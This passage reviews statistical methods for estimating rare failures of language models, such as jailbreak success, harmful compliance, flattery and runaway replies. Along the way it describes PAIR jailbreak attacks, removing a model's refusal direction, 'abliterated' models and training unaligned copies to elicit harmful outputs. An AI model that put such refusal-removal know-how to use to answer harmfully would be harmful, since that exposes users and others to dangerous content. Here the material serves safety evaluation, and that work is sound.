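The table gives the mean shifted-power Bregman loss over the eight input distributions. At α = 1.5, an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor have equal loss, and at α = 2 the underestimate has the higher loss.

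| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS clearly does better than QLD on the smallest and largest models. The two nearly tie on the 2-layer model because of the hexadecimal prompts. Without those prompts, the average losses would be 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD. ITGIS and MHIS do far worse than either, with average losses between 225 and 707.

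At α = 2, the ranking reverses on all three models. GA-AMLS is usually closer to the truth, but it makes more extreme underestimates, and these dominate the average loss. A single estimate 10,000 times too low can add 39 to the average, while the average would be only 8.2 if all 256 estimates in a set were 10,000 times too high.

GA-AMLS's lead at α = 1.5 is also less secure than it appears in the table, because it depends partly on targets with noisy reference probabilities. When Parulekar and Liu removed targets with fewer than 20 or 50 hits in the reference runs, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model. It still did better on all three models for targets with 50 to 200 hits, or probabilities of about 1 to 5 in 100 million, but QLD was sometimes better for more common targets.

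Repeating a GA-AMLS run does little to reveal a bad estimate. For a typical token, five runs varied by about a quarter or less, but the average error varied across tokens with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude.

GA-AMLS is also slow, taking about 400 seconds per token on one of the models, around 300 times as long as QLD. Parulekar and Liu's operation counts imply that it uses as much arithmetic per token as about 8 million ordinary model runs. For 256 target tokens, that is equivalent to about 2 billion runs, nearly half the number used to estimate the reference probabilities. Because ordinary runs provide counts for every token at once, GA-AMLS saves little computation over counting when there are many targets and the model is tiny. It should compare better on a large model, because the walk repeats only the last step of the model's computation.

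### SCARCE: learning the score

GA-AMLS has a natural score because its event concerns one token. For an event such as a harmful reply, Wang and colleagues build a score from labelled examples of failures and normal cases. An encoder turns these examples into embeddings, and the score measures how close a new embedding is to the failures. One version measures how far the embedding lies along the line from the average normal case to the average failure. Another uses the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most. Each level is the score that the top tenth of the samples reach.

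Such a score rarely separates failures perfectly, so in the language model experiments the cascade of levels estimates the probability of a stand-in event A, a score above some cut-off. A correction then gives

μ = P(A) × precision / recall,

where precision is the share of A that consists of real failures and recall is the share of real failures that fall in A. The formula is exact if both shares come from the distribution of interest. Suppose A contains 25% of failures and 0.1% of harmless cases. If a tenth of the calibration examples are failures, the precision is 97%. If failures are really one in 10,000, the precision is only 2.4%, and using the calibration figure would make the estimate 40 times too high. One can measure precision by labelling cases that fall in A, but recall also requires a representative sample of the failures outside A, which is hard to get when failures are rare.

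### The guarantee against upward drift

SCARCE chooses each level from the same samples that it uses for the estimate, and one might worry that this, or stopping at a convenient moment, inflates the result. Wang and colleagues compare the running estimate with the true probability of the level reached so far:

M = (product of recorded shares) / (product of true conditional probabilities).

M starts at 1. They assume that, given everything seen so far, the expected share recorded at each level is no higher than the true conditional probability. The expected value of M then never rises from one level to the next, which makes M a supermartingale. A standard result called Ville's inequality gives

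Pr[M reaches 1/δ at any level] ≤ δ.

With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the running estimate is ever at least 20 times the true value. The bound covers all levels together, so it still holds if someone stops the run early.

This guarantee limits only overestimates. An estimate of one in a million would imply, at 95% confidence, that the true probability is above one in 20 million, but would give no upper bound. An appendix to the paper calls the estimate "a statistically valid upper bound", which is backwards. An estimator that always returned zero would satisfy the guarantee, as would the splitting runs that missed most of the event in the earlier two-branch example.

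The assumption is also doubtful as stated. At every level before the last, the recorded share is one tenth by construction, so the true conditional probability would have to be at least one tenth every time. With independent samples, it would be slightly below one tenth about half the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of this error isn't guaranteed, and rely on their experiments to show that it has little effect. With many well-mixed samples, the error is tiny compared with a factor of 20, but a random walk that mixes poorly could make it larger. The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes in precision or recall.

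### How SCARCE did on digits and jailbreaks

The first test measured how often a random change to an image of a handwritten digit altered a classifier's answer, using 100 images. A million naive runs per image gave an average reference probability of 0.4026%. The five best versions of SCARCE averaged 0.402% to 0.403%, while ordinary subset simulation averaged 0.96%. SCARCE's mean absolute error was about 400 to 500 times smaller than that of ordinary subset simulation.

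That is a large gain over a poor baseline. Wang and colleagues attribute the baseline's overestimates to a badly set threshold. Failures were also not very rare, averaging 0.4%, and SCARCE used 660,000 to 715,000 runs per image, only about a third fewer than the reference.

In the second test, another language model wrote jailbreak attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and revised them over several turns, using a method called PAIR. The judge was Llama-Guard-3-8B, whose internal activations also provided the embeddings. Wang and colleagues imagined a population of users in which a share η are attackers, and took the reference probability to be η times the attack's success rate. With the first principal component as the score, the estimates differed from the reference by 2.6% on average for values of η from 0.001 to 0.1.

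The reference probabilities were uncertain by about 28% either way. An estimate from independent data would usually differ from them by more than 2.6%, so the agreement probably reflects shared data more than accuracy. Splitting was also unnecessary, because the attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. About 2,000 attacks sampled without splitting would be enough to estimate their success rate to within 10%, and multiplying that rate by η would give the same quantity. This product excludes failures among ordinary users. If η is 0.001 and attacks succeed 10% of the time, a failure in one ordinary conversation in 10,000 would double the overall rate.

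The choice of score greatly affected accuracy. One of the best scores for digits (the line between the averages, rotated by 90 degrees) had a mean relative error of about 4,000% on jailbreaks. The principal-component score carried over to attacks resembling those of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, but its correction had to be recalibrated on labelled examples of the new attacks. The estimate was 42% too low with the old precision and recall, and within 3% of the true value after recalibration.

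### RARETRAP: moving the source of the prompt

Eshra and colleagues avoid both a fitted prior and labelled failures by defining the input distribution themselves. Each particle is a vector z of 200 independent standard normal numbers. A small language model, separate from the one under test or the same one, supplies an embedding for every token in its vocabulary. For each of 40 positions, the method computes

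e_i = m + C^(1/2) Q R_i z,

where m and C are the mean and covariance of those token embeddings, Q is a fixed random matrix that maps 200 numbers into the embedding space, and R_i is a fixed random rotation for position i. It picks the token whose embedding is nearest to e_i and sends the resulting text to the model under test.

This solves the problem of moving through discrete text, because a small change to z usually changes few tokens or none. The walk is the modified version from Au and Beck's subset simulation. It proposes a small change to each number in z in turn, runs the model on the new prompt, and keeps the change only if the reply reaches the current level. With 1,000 particles and a survival rate of one tenth, each new level takes 900 model runs.

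Eshra and colleagues studied two behaviours, writing replies of at least 20,000 tokens and writing replies that repeat themselves. Their repetition score is 1 minus the product of the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences. The score reaches their cut-off of 0.99 when about a fifth of the sequences of each length are distinct. They tested ten open-weight models on both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on length alone. The table gives a selection.

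| Model under test | Event | Source of token embeddings | Estimate | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 20,000 tokens | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.00 | 200 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 20,000 tokens | Itself | 0.545 | 200 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 20,000 tokens | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0093 | 2,800 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20,000 tokens | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0131 | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | Repetition | Itself | 4.1 × 10^-4 | 3,700 |
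| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 20,000 tokens | Qwen3-0.6B | 3.4 × 10^-4 | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium effort | 6,000 tokens | Qwen3-0.6B | 2.3 × 10^-4 | 3,700 |

If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts trigger the event, the method stops after those 200 runs and reports the naive estimate without any splitting. This happened in 16 of the 40 open-weight cases.

For the smallest probability in the table, the variance formula for splitting gives a relative error of about 17% if the particles are independent. Naive sampling would need about 140,000 runs to match that, 38 times as many as splitting. If copied particles stay so similar that the later levels are only a quarter as informative, the ratio falls to about 12. For an event with a probability of 1%, the ratio is at most about 3.

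Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with naive sampling in four cases, running RARETRAP five times in each. The average of the five runs always fell within the 95% interval from naive sampling, as did most individual runs. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover.

Ties are one known source of error. If 15% of the particles share the score at the next level, they all survive, but the method still records a share of 10%, so that factor is a third too low. Ties are likely because different values of z can produce the same prompt, and many runaway replies stop at the same token limit. The two commercial models also sampled their replies at random, whereas the method assumes a fixed reply to each prompt. The estimate can still be valid if each particle keeps the reply that got it through, but it is then a probability over both random prompts and random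 replies.

### Access, bias and real prompts

Of the three methods, only RARETRAP always uses actual prompts as particles, so a developer can read the prompts that reached the last level, run them again or train on them. The activations in GA-AMLS, like those in QLD, may match no prompt. The GA-AMLS prior gives some probability to every region of activation space, so the method can return a positive estimate for a token that no prompt would produce. In SCARCE, every embedding belongs to a real input if the walk moves inputs, but the embeddings may not match any possible reply if the walk moves them directly, as a population built from stored embeddings would allow.

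The prompts in RARETRAP are strings of tokens chosen using random numbers, and users would rarely write anything like them. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. If none of the blocked prompts could have led to a long reply, the rate of long replies among the rest is nearly four times the reported rate. Reply length also depends heavily on how the prompts are generated. When Eshra and colleagues switched to a simpler random projection that ignores how the token embeddings are distributed, Nemotron Nano's median reply fell from the limit of about 20,000 tokens to 592. They therefore present the estimates as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as failure rates in actual use.

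GA-AMLS can start from a log of real prompts because it needs only their activations, but it requires access to the model's internals, and the final activation must determine whether the event occurs. SCARCE can score replies from a closed model if someone has already collected failures representative of those that will occur. RARETRAP works through an ordinary paid interface, but only for events with a graded score, and even a score like reply length can have gaps. For Nemotron Nano, the levels went from 637 tokens to 1,267 and then to 20,000.

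## Sampling from an altered copy of the model

When the prompt is fixed and only the output is random, the model provides p. The proposal can be a copy of the model altered to show the target behaviour more often.

### The weight of a whole output

Under each copy, the probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For an output y of T tokens written in reply to the prompt x, dividing p by q therefore gives the importance weight as a product of per-token ratios:

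w(y) = Π p(y_t | x, earlier tokens) / q(y_t | x, earlier tokens), with t running from 1 to T.

Suppose the altered copy generates three tokens to which it assigns probabilities 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the original model assigns them 0.001, 0.5 and 0.8. The ratios of original to altered probability are 0.0025, 0.83 and 1, and their product, the weight, is about 0.002. If 400 of 1,000 draws were hits with this weight, μ-hat would be about 8 in 10,000. Sampling already produces the altered copy's probabilities, and one pass of the original over the finished text gives the original's.

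The prompt adds no factors to the weight, however long it is. In a conversation, the user's later messages add none either, as long as the same simulated user writes them for the original model and the altered copy. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to such conversations, and to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, but they tested neither extension. For a model that reasons first, the weight includes a ratio for every token of the reasoning, even if the judge reads only the answer.

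### Steering, mixing and switching

Angell and colleagues make the altered copy by changing the model's activations while it generates text. For harmful requests, they compare activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a "refusal direction", then remove part of each activation's component along it. Removing more makes harmful answers more common but also makes the text less like the original model's.

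They have two ways to bring the steered copy closer to the original. One is to mix the two models' probabilities at every token:

q(y_t | …) = (1 − a) × steered(y_t | …) + a × p(y_t | …).

Each token's ratio is then at most 1/a, but the full weight is the product of these ratios and can still be very large. With a = 1/2 and 100 tokens, it could reach 2^100, or about 10^30. Drawing half of the complete outputs from the original model would limit every weight to 2.

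The other is to let the steered copy write only the first few tokens and the original write the rest. The ratio for every later token is then exactly 1. With a ratio of 1.1 at each steered token, steering only the first ten of 100 tokens cuts the weight from nearly 14,000 to 2.6. This suits refusals because the opening words often determine whether the model refuses. In one of their examples, Llama's refusal starts with "I can't provide information" and its harmful answer starts with "I can provide you with general information".

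The proposal can still miss harmful answers that start differently. Suppose the original model opens with a compliant phrase once in 10,000 outputs and then always answers harmfully. The rest of the time it opens with a refusal, but 1 in 1,000 of these outputs goes on to give a harmful answer anyway. The true μ is about 0.0011, and most of it comes from answers that follow a refusal. If the proposal opens with a refusal only 1% of the time, 1,000 draws will include about ten such openings, with a 99% chance that none leads to a harmful answer. The estimate is then about 0.0001, or 11 times too low, even though the hits have nearly equal weights.

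In this case, 10,000 ordinary outputs would contain about 11 harmful ones, enough to reveal the mistake. If both probabilities were 1,000 times smaller, the same number of outputs would probably contain none.

### Choosing the settings

The strength of the steering, the mixing share and the switching point all affect the variance. Angell and colleagues choose them with a version of the cross-entropy method:

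1. Generate a set of outputs, picking the three settings at random for each one.
2. Judge the outputs, and compute an importance weight for each hit.
3. For every combination of settings on a grid, compute the log-probability it would give to each hit.
4. Choose the combination with the highest weighted sum of these log-probabilities.

The aim is again to get as close as possible to p(y | event). Trying another combination requires only another pass over the existing outputs. The search used 10% of the requests, and the winning combination was then used for all of them. For each model tested, it gave a smaller error than the alternatives with other steering strengths.

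The search needs hits, because every combination scores zero without them. A single combination also can't suit every request equally well, and it may poorly cover a request whose harmful answers are unlike those in the 10%.

### How the estimates compared with counting

The reference probabilities came from the 10,000 ordinary outputs per StrongREJECT request. In those outputs, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of requests. Phi-4 did so for 27.1% of requests, up from 1.0% with one greedy output per request.

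Angell and colleagues then drew 1,000 outputs per request from the proposal, and most of the estimates were close to the counted rates. They report that this method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples and that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around 10^-4. These figures exclude the search for settings and the extra pass needed to compute each weight.

The reference values are also imprecise at such low probabilities. A reference value of 10^-4 comes from a single hit, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 × 10^-6 to 5.6 × 10^-4. Even with ten hits, which give an estimate of 10^-3, the interval runs from 4.8 × 10^-4 to 1.8 × 10^-3. Agreement with these values shows that the method gets roughly the right order of magnitude, but a twofold error could easily go unnoticed.

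The comparison excludes every request with no hits among the 10,000 ordinary outputs, according to a footnote. Going by the shares above, this removes about a quarter of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and nearly three quarters for Phi-4. As with the cut-off in Wu and Hilton's benchmark, this makes the lowest references too high on average. If a request with a true probability of 10^-5 is included, its reference is at least ten times too high. The exclusion could also hide bad overestimates. An estimate of 1% for a request with no hits in 10,000 outputs would almost certainly be wrong, but the comparison would leave it out.

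The smallest estimates have no independent check. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5.0 × 10^-12, about 60 million times lower than the upper bound that 10,000 harmless outputs would give. This means the harmful outputs sampled from the proposal are extremely improbable under the original model, but there may be more probable ones that were not sampled.

Angell and colleagues also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B flatter the user or make up facts, using 20 leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

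### Forecasting the worst request

Estimates for individual requests can feed a forecast about requests nobody has tested. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts in the distribution whose failure probability μ(x) is at most τ. If n new prompts are independent draws from that distribution, all of them stay at or below τ with probability F(τ)ⁿ, so

Pr[the worst of n prompts exceeds τ] = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

Angell and colleagues estimate F from an evaluation set. If one in 1,000 evaluation prompts has a failure probability above 0.5, the forecast is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will also have one above 0.5. This is the chance of receiving such a prompt, which the model may still answer safely.

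They tested the forecast on the Grok-3 rewordings, using 30% for evaluation and treating the other 70% as deployment, and the forecast was accurate at several thresholds. But the 7,725 rewordings covered only 309 requests. If they split the individual rewordings at random, as their description suggests, practically every request had versions in both parts. In that case, the test shows that the forecast works for new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set, which is easier than forecasting for new requests.

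Independence is also doubtful in real use, where someone who gets a refusal may try again with slightly different words. A thousand prompts may then contain only a few dozen separate requests, and the forecast will be too high. A more dangerous error occurs if the evaluation set has no example of the worst kind of prompt. The estimate of F(τ) is 1 for any τ above the largest value in the set, so the forecast is zero however many prompts arrive. Extreme value theory provides curves for extrapolating beyond the largest value, but Angell and colleagues don't use them here.

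Extrapolation wouldn't necessarily help anyway, because the evaluation data may contain no sign of the tail that matters. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) studies a mixture of ordinary tasks and a few with a high failure rate, such as adversarially optimized prompts. The high-failure tasks are rare enough to be missing from most small evaluation sets, but about three of them are expected in deployment. In the paper, fine-tuning the model to make its failures easier to forecast substantially improved the forecasts without hurting performance on the main task.

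### Iterative Unalignment

Steering requires examples of the target behaviour, and choosing the settings requires hits. If the event is rare enough, getting either may be as hard as the original problem. Yang and colleagues avoid this with Iterative Unalignment, which trains the altered copy by changing the model's learned parameters. It uses LoRA, a technique that adds a small set of trainable parameters to a model.

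Training needs a signal before the event has ever occurred. They call this signal a surrogate. If the event is that token v appears somewhere in an output of L tokens, the surrogate is

S(y) = (1/L) × Σ log q(v | the text before position ℓ), with ℓ running from 1 to L.

The surrogate measures how close the copy came to writing v at each position, so it has a useful gradient even if v never appears. It is used only to guide the search, and the event is still a yes-or-no property of the finished output.

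For events without an obvious surrogate, Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary condition of the event as the surrogate. If the event is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting important data, the surrogate could reward the delete command alone. Many outputs would then contain the command without the permissions. These would waste samples but contribute zero to the estimate. A surrogate that is too narrow is worse, because training then neglects some ways of reaching the event, which causes under-coverage.

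Rewarding the surrogate alone would make the copy write v constantly, in text the original would never produce. A second term, the regularizer, penalizes this:

R(y) = Σ KL(q(· | the text before ℓ) ‖ p(· | the text before ℓ)).

Each term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, averaged under the altered copy. A batch of samples measures the divergence in R fairly well because it depends mostly on outputs the copy produces often. Penalizing the χ² in the variance formula given earlier might be more direct, but its largest contributions come from outputs the copy rarely produces, which a batch will usually miss.

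The method combines the two terms as follows:

1. Draw 128 outputs from the current copy, which starts out identical to the original.
2. Compute the importance weight of each output and check whether it shows the event.
3. Change the copy slightly in the direction that raises the average of S(y) − λR(y), treating the sampled outputs as fixed.
4. Compute the effective sample size as a share of the number of draws. Increase λ if this share is below its target, and reduce λ if it is above.
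5. Repeat for 300 rounds, then freeze the copy.
6. Draw fresh outputs from the frozen copy and compute μ-hat with their exact weights.

The share in step 4 is

(sum of the weights)² / (number of draws × sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size divided by the number of draws equals 1 if all the weights are the same. Until a tenth of the batch shows the event, the calculation uses the whole batch and the target ratio is 0.005. After that, it uses only the samples that show the event and the target is 0.1, so ten of those samples need to be worth one equally weighted draw. The penalty strength λ starts at 10, and the published settings let it fall by up to about 1% per round but rise by no more than 0.1%, so the feedback mostly relaxes a penalty that was strict at the start.

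The feedback helped in tests. When λ was fixed at too small a value, the copy concentrated on a few outputs and the estimates were far too low, while too large a value left the event rare. Measuring the divergence on the original model's outputs also failed, because those outputs almost never contained the event. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these controls can detect a way for the event to occur that the copy never samples.

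### Results on events with known probabilities

Yang and colleagues tested the method on their 319 events with reference probabilities, using GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. For single-token events with probabilities from 10^-9 to 10^-7, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, with training included. With 128 draws after training, the average quantile log error on GPT-2 was 1.17, which means that for a typical event, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

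For 50-token outputs with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten, while naive sampling would need 92 million. Not counting training, Iterative Unalignment needed fewer samples than naive sampling to reach the same accuracy in 230 of the 235 single-token cases compared.

Training matters more for common events. The table shows some of the events that require three tokens in a ten-token output, again with 95% of estimates within a factor of ten. A saving below 1 means naive sampling was more efficient.

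| Required tokens | μ | Naive samples | Draws after training | Saving in samples | Saving including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in order | 2.6 × 10^-3 | 1,156 | 96 | 12 | 0.017 |
| "a", "the", "king", in order | 3.0 × 10^-5 | 99,215 | 256 | 388 | 1.4 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in order | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090 | 35 |
| "the", "was", "village", any order | 8.1 × 10^-5 | 37,162 | 640 | 58 | 0.56 |
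| "the", "was", "connect", any order | 3.7 × 10^-6 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 196 | 11 |

These figures imply that training took about as long as generating 68,000 ordinary outputs. Naive sampling is the better choice when it needs fewer outputs than that. It can also use the same outputs to estimate any number of events, whereas this method requires training a separate copy of the model for each one. For someone estimating 60 events, an 800-fold saving could shrink to as little as about 13-fold.

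Allowing any order makes the problem harder, because the copy has to cover six possible orders instead of one. Gemma-2 was also harder than GPT-2, needing about 1,400 draws instead of about 350 for ten-token outputs with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary may be partly responsible, but with only two models, the effect of vocabulary is hard to separate from that of size or training.

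Yang and colleagues also tried changing less of the model, by training a single vector to add to either the activations or the logits. Both versions lost more of their advantage as the required accuracy increased. The activation version resembles the steering used by Angell and colleagues, but nobody has compared the two full methods directly. Yang and colleagues left out Angell and colleagues' method because it needs examples and hits that are hard to get for such rare events.

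The surrogates in these tests are close to ideal because they favor the words that define the event. In a small experiment with less suitable surrogates, Yang and colleagues used a copy trained to write "connect" to estimate the probabilities of other events. Errors grew when the event also required other words, and when other words could trigger it without "connect". A surrogate for "gives usable instructions for a poison" would probably fit much less well, but they didn't test one.

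Of the two methods, one gives estimates for harmful answers, but the small estimates can't be verified. The other's estimates have been verified down to about 10^-9, but only for artificial events.

### Extrapolating along a path between two models

A third approach also uses an altered copy but computes no importance weights. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often Qwen 3 4B complies with harmful requests. They start from an "abliterated" version of the model, from which someone has removed the refusal direction, and define a series of models between the two:

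logits(α) = α × original logits + (1 − α) × abliterated logits.

At α = 0 this is the abliterated model, and at α = 1 it is the original. Pernice and Aranguri observed that once the compliance rate is well below 1, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, uses this as follows:

1. Starting at α = 0.95, move toward 0 in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 outputs at each step, until at least half of them comply.
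2. Move back toward 1, drawing 13 to 100 outputs at each step, and stop when none complies.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate.
4. Read off the value of the line at α = 1.

If the rate is 10% at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6, the line gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model. If fewer than two steps give a nonzero rate, the method returns a default of 1 in a million. This happened for fewer than 1 prompt in 100.

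The figure of 30 times fewer outputs applies to sorting prompts, not to the accuracy of the probabilities. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts from HarmBench (another public set of harmful requests) with which the model never complied in 100 outputs, and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. They measured the sorting by AUROC, the chance that a random prompt from the group with compliance gets a higher estimate than a random one from the other group. AUROC would stay the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too high. They plot the fitted line against the counted rate for some prompts but give no average error.

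The grouping also requires a judge that is almost never wrong. If the judge flagged one harmless output in 100,000, 63% of perfectly safe prompts would be grouped with the prompts that produced compliance.

Logit Path Extrapolation also sorted the prompts better than importance sampling did. But the importance sampling in this comparison drew from the abliterated model without the mixing, switching or tuning that Angell and colleagues use to reduce the variance, so the result doesn't show that extrapolation is better than their full method.

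### When the straight line could fail

Extrapolation avoids the unstable product of ratios, so its estimates can vary much less from run to run, but they are no longer unbiased. If the true relationship isn't a straight line all the way to the original model, drawing more outputs at the same values of α will reduce the variance but won't remove the bias.

With 13 outputs per step, the lowest nonzero rate one can observe is 1 in 13, or 7.7%. The line is then fitted to rates from 50% down to 7.7%, less than one order of magnitude, and must be extended across nearly four more to reach a rate of 10^-5. Stopping at the first zero also favours steps that happened to have a hit, which may make the line too shallow and the estimate too high.

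In the example above, suppose the slope doubles after α = 0.6. The measured rates don't change, but the true rate at α = 1 is one in a million, so the estimate is 100 times too high.

The opposite error, underestimating the rate, is more worrying for safety. Suppose most compliance happens because the model's refusal is weak, and this becomes rarer as α rises. Suppose the model also misreads the request as harmless on one output in 100,000, whatever the value of α. That constant rate is too small to notice next to compliance rates of 1% or more, so the line reflects only weak refusals. If the line reaches 10^-7 at α = 1, the true rate is about 100 times higher.

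Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight-line relationship is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere. They tested it on one pair of models that differ by a single removed direction. A pair that differs in more ways, or a behaviour that has little to do with refusal, might give a different curve.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes the assumption explicit. Let f be the natural logarithm of the failure rate, s its slope and c its curvature at the amplified model α* where one takes the measurements. The rate at another level β is then given by

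f(β) ≈ f(α*) + (β − α*)s + ½(β − α*)²c.

ALE keeps the first two terms and drops the third. It gets the rate and the slope from one batch of judged outputs, because the token probabilities give the effect of amplification on each output's probability. The slope is how fast an output's log-probability changes with α, averaged over the failures in the batch. This requires fewer judged outputs than fitting a line to several batches, but it provides no other points along the path to check for a bend.

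The dropped term grows with the square of the distance. With a curvature of 4.6, the estimate is ten times too low at a distance of 1 and about 10,000 times too low at a distance of 2. When two causes of failure each follow a straight line but with different slopes, their combined curve always has positive curvature, so the estimate is too low.

The interpolated models could also be proposals for importance sampling, since their token probabilities are known exactly. This would remove the need for a straight line, but the weights would again be products of ratios, with the variance that causes.

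## Reallocating effort among partly written outputs

An altered copy's importance weights vary so much because the copy assigns tokens different probabilities than the original model does. Another approach samples every token from the original model, but generates more continuations from some prefixes (partly written outputs) than from others. This is multilevel splitting applied to text, with prefixes as the particles.

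### Weighted Ensemble

Huber and Kim introduced Weighted Ensemble in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models. Ordinary splitting discards every particle that falls below a level. Weighted Ensemble keeps some of the unpromising prefixes and makes them stand for the rest:

1. Start N empty outputs, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the original model extend each one by a few tokens.
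3. Sort the prefixes into groups whose members should have similar chances of ending in the event.
4. Give every group about the same number of places. Fill them by drawing from the group's members with replacement, in proportion to their weights.
5. Divide the group's total weight equally among its places.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the outputs are complete, then add up the weights of those that show the event.

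Suppose four prefixes each have weight 1/4. One has a 10% chance of ending in the event, and the other three have chances of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the model finishes all four, the expected estimate is (0.1 + 0.001 + 0.002 + 0.003)/4 = 0.0265.

The promising prefix can instead form one group and the other three another, with two places per group. The promising prefix becomes two copies of weight 1/8, which contribute 2 × 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.025 on average. The ordinary group has a total weight of 3/4, so each of its places has weight 3/8. Each place is equally likely to go to any of the three prefixes, so its average chance is 0.002 and the group contributes 2 × 3/8 × 0.002 = 0.0015 on average. The sum is again 0.0265, but the variance falls from 0.0060 to 0.0034 because the promising prefix gets two tries.

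The choice of groups changes the variance of the estimate but not its expected value. If the promising prefix shares a group with the two least promising ones, it has a 44% chance of getting neither place. The variance is then 0.0094, which is higher than without reallocation.

For large N, Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate is σ²/N, where σ² is a sum over all groups at all checkpoints (the points where reallocation can happen):

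σ² = Σ (π²/α)(U + V).

Here π is the probability that a prefix from the original model falls in the group, and α is the group's share of the places. V measures how much the chance of the event differs among prefixes in the group, and U measures how much the next stretch of text changes that chance on average. Ideal groups make V zero, but U remains because the model still samples text at random. Weighted Ensemble has lower variance than naive sampling only if σ² is below μ(1 − μ).

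### Grouping prefixes by the model's internal state

Liu and colleagues first group prefixes by the model's activations, which other research has found can predict properties of the finished response early on. They average a layer's activations over the tokens written so far and use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group prefixes with similar averages. They don't use the judge's score on the unfinished text this early because a story that will turn toxic may look like any other after a few words. At a later checkpoint, they switch to grouping by that score.

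The method gives each cluster the same number of places, without ranking the prefixes or identifying which cluster is dangerous. Unusual clusters therefore get more attempts than they would under naive sampling, which helps if the prefixes that lead to the event tend to be in them.

The first test used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories, and a toxicity classifier. For one prompt about a girl who finds a huge cabinet, a million outputs from naive sampling gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10^-5. The table shows results over repeated runs, with 14,336 outputs per estimate. The gain is the variance of naive sampling divided by the method's variance. The naive row and the last two gains were calculated from the other figures in the same way.

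| Method | Mean estimate (× 10^-5) | Standard deviation between runs (× 10^-5) | Zero estimates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 0.47 |
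| Steered copy (Angell and colleagues) | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 0.63 |

The best version of Weighted Ensemble almost always returns a positive estimate, whereas naive sampling usually returns zero. But it only halves the variance, and the standard deviation of a single estimate is still larger than the probability being estimated. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 3.7 million outputs, compared with 8 million for naive sampling.

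Grouping by score alone made 97% of the final outputs toxic but gave higher variance than naive sampling. The effective sample size is also misleading here, because many outputs are continuations of the same few prefixes. It was about 750 for the best version, which would imply an error of about 4% if the outputs were independent.

Liu and colleagues also report how far each mean estimate was from the reference, with differences as small as 1%. The reference is too imprecise for such fine comparisons, since it comes from only 13 toxic outputs and has a relative error of about 28%.

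### Harmful requests and changed definitions

The second test used StrongREJECT requests on larger models, with 1,024 outputs per estimate and 10,000 naive outputs for reference. The table gives the estimates for Llama-3.1-8B in three categories.

| Category | Reference | Weighted Ensemble | Steered copy | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
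| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.57% | 0 |

Weighted Ensemble came closest in all three, but these events aren't rare. At a rate of 2.6%, naive sampling of 1,024 outputs would produce about 27 harmful ones, enough for an error of about 19%. The rival methods also seem to have worked badly. On disinformation, the steered copy gave harmful answers only 2.3% of the time, slightly less often than the original model. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a well-tuned steered copy would do.

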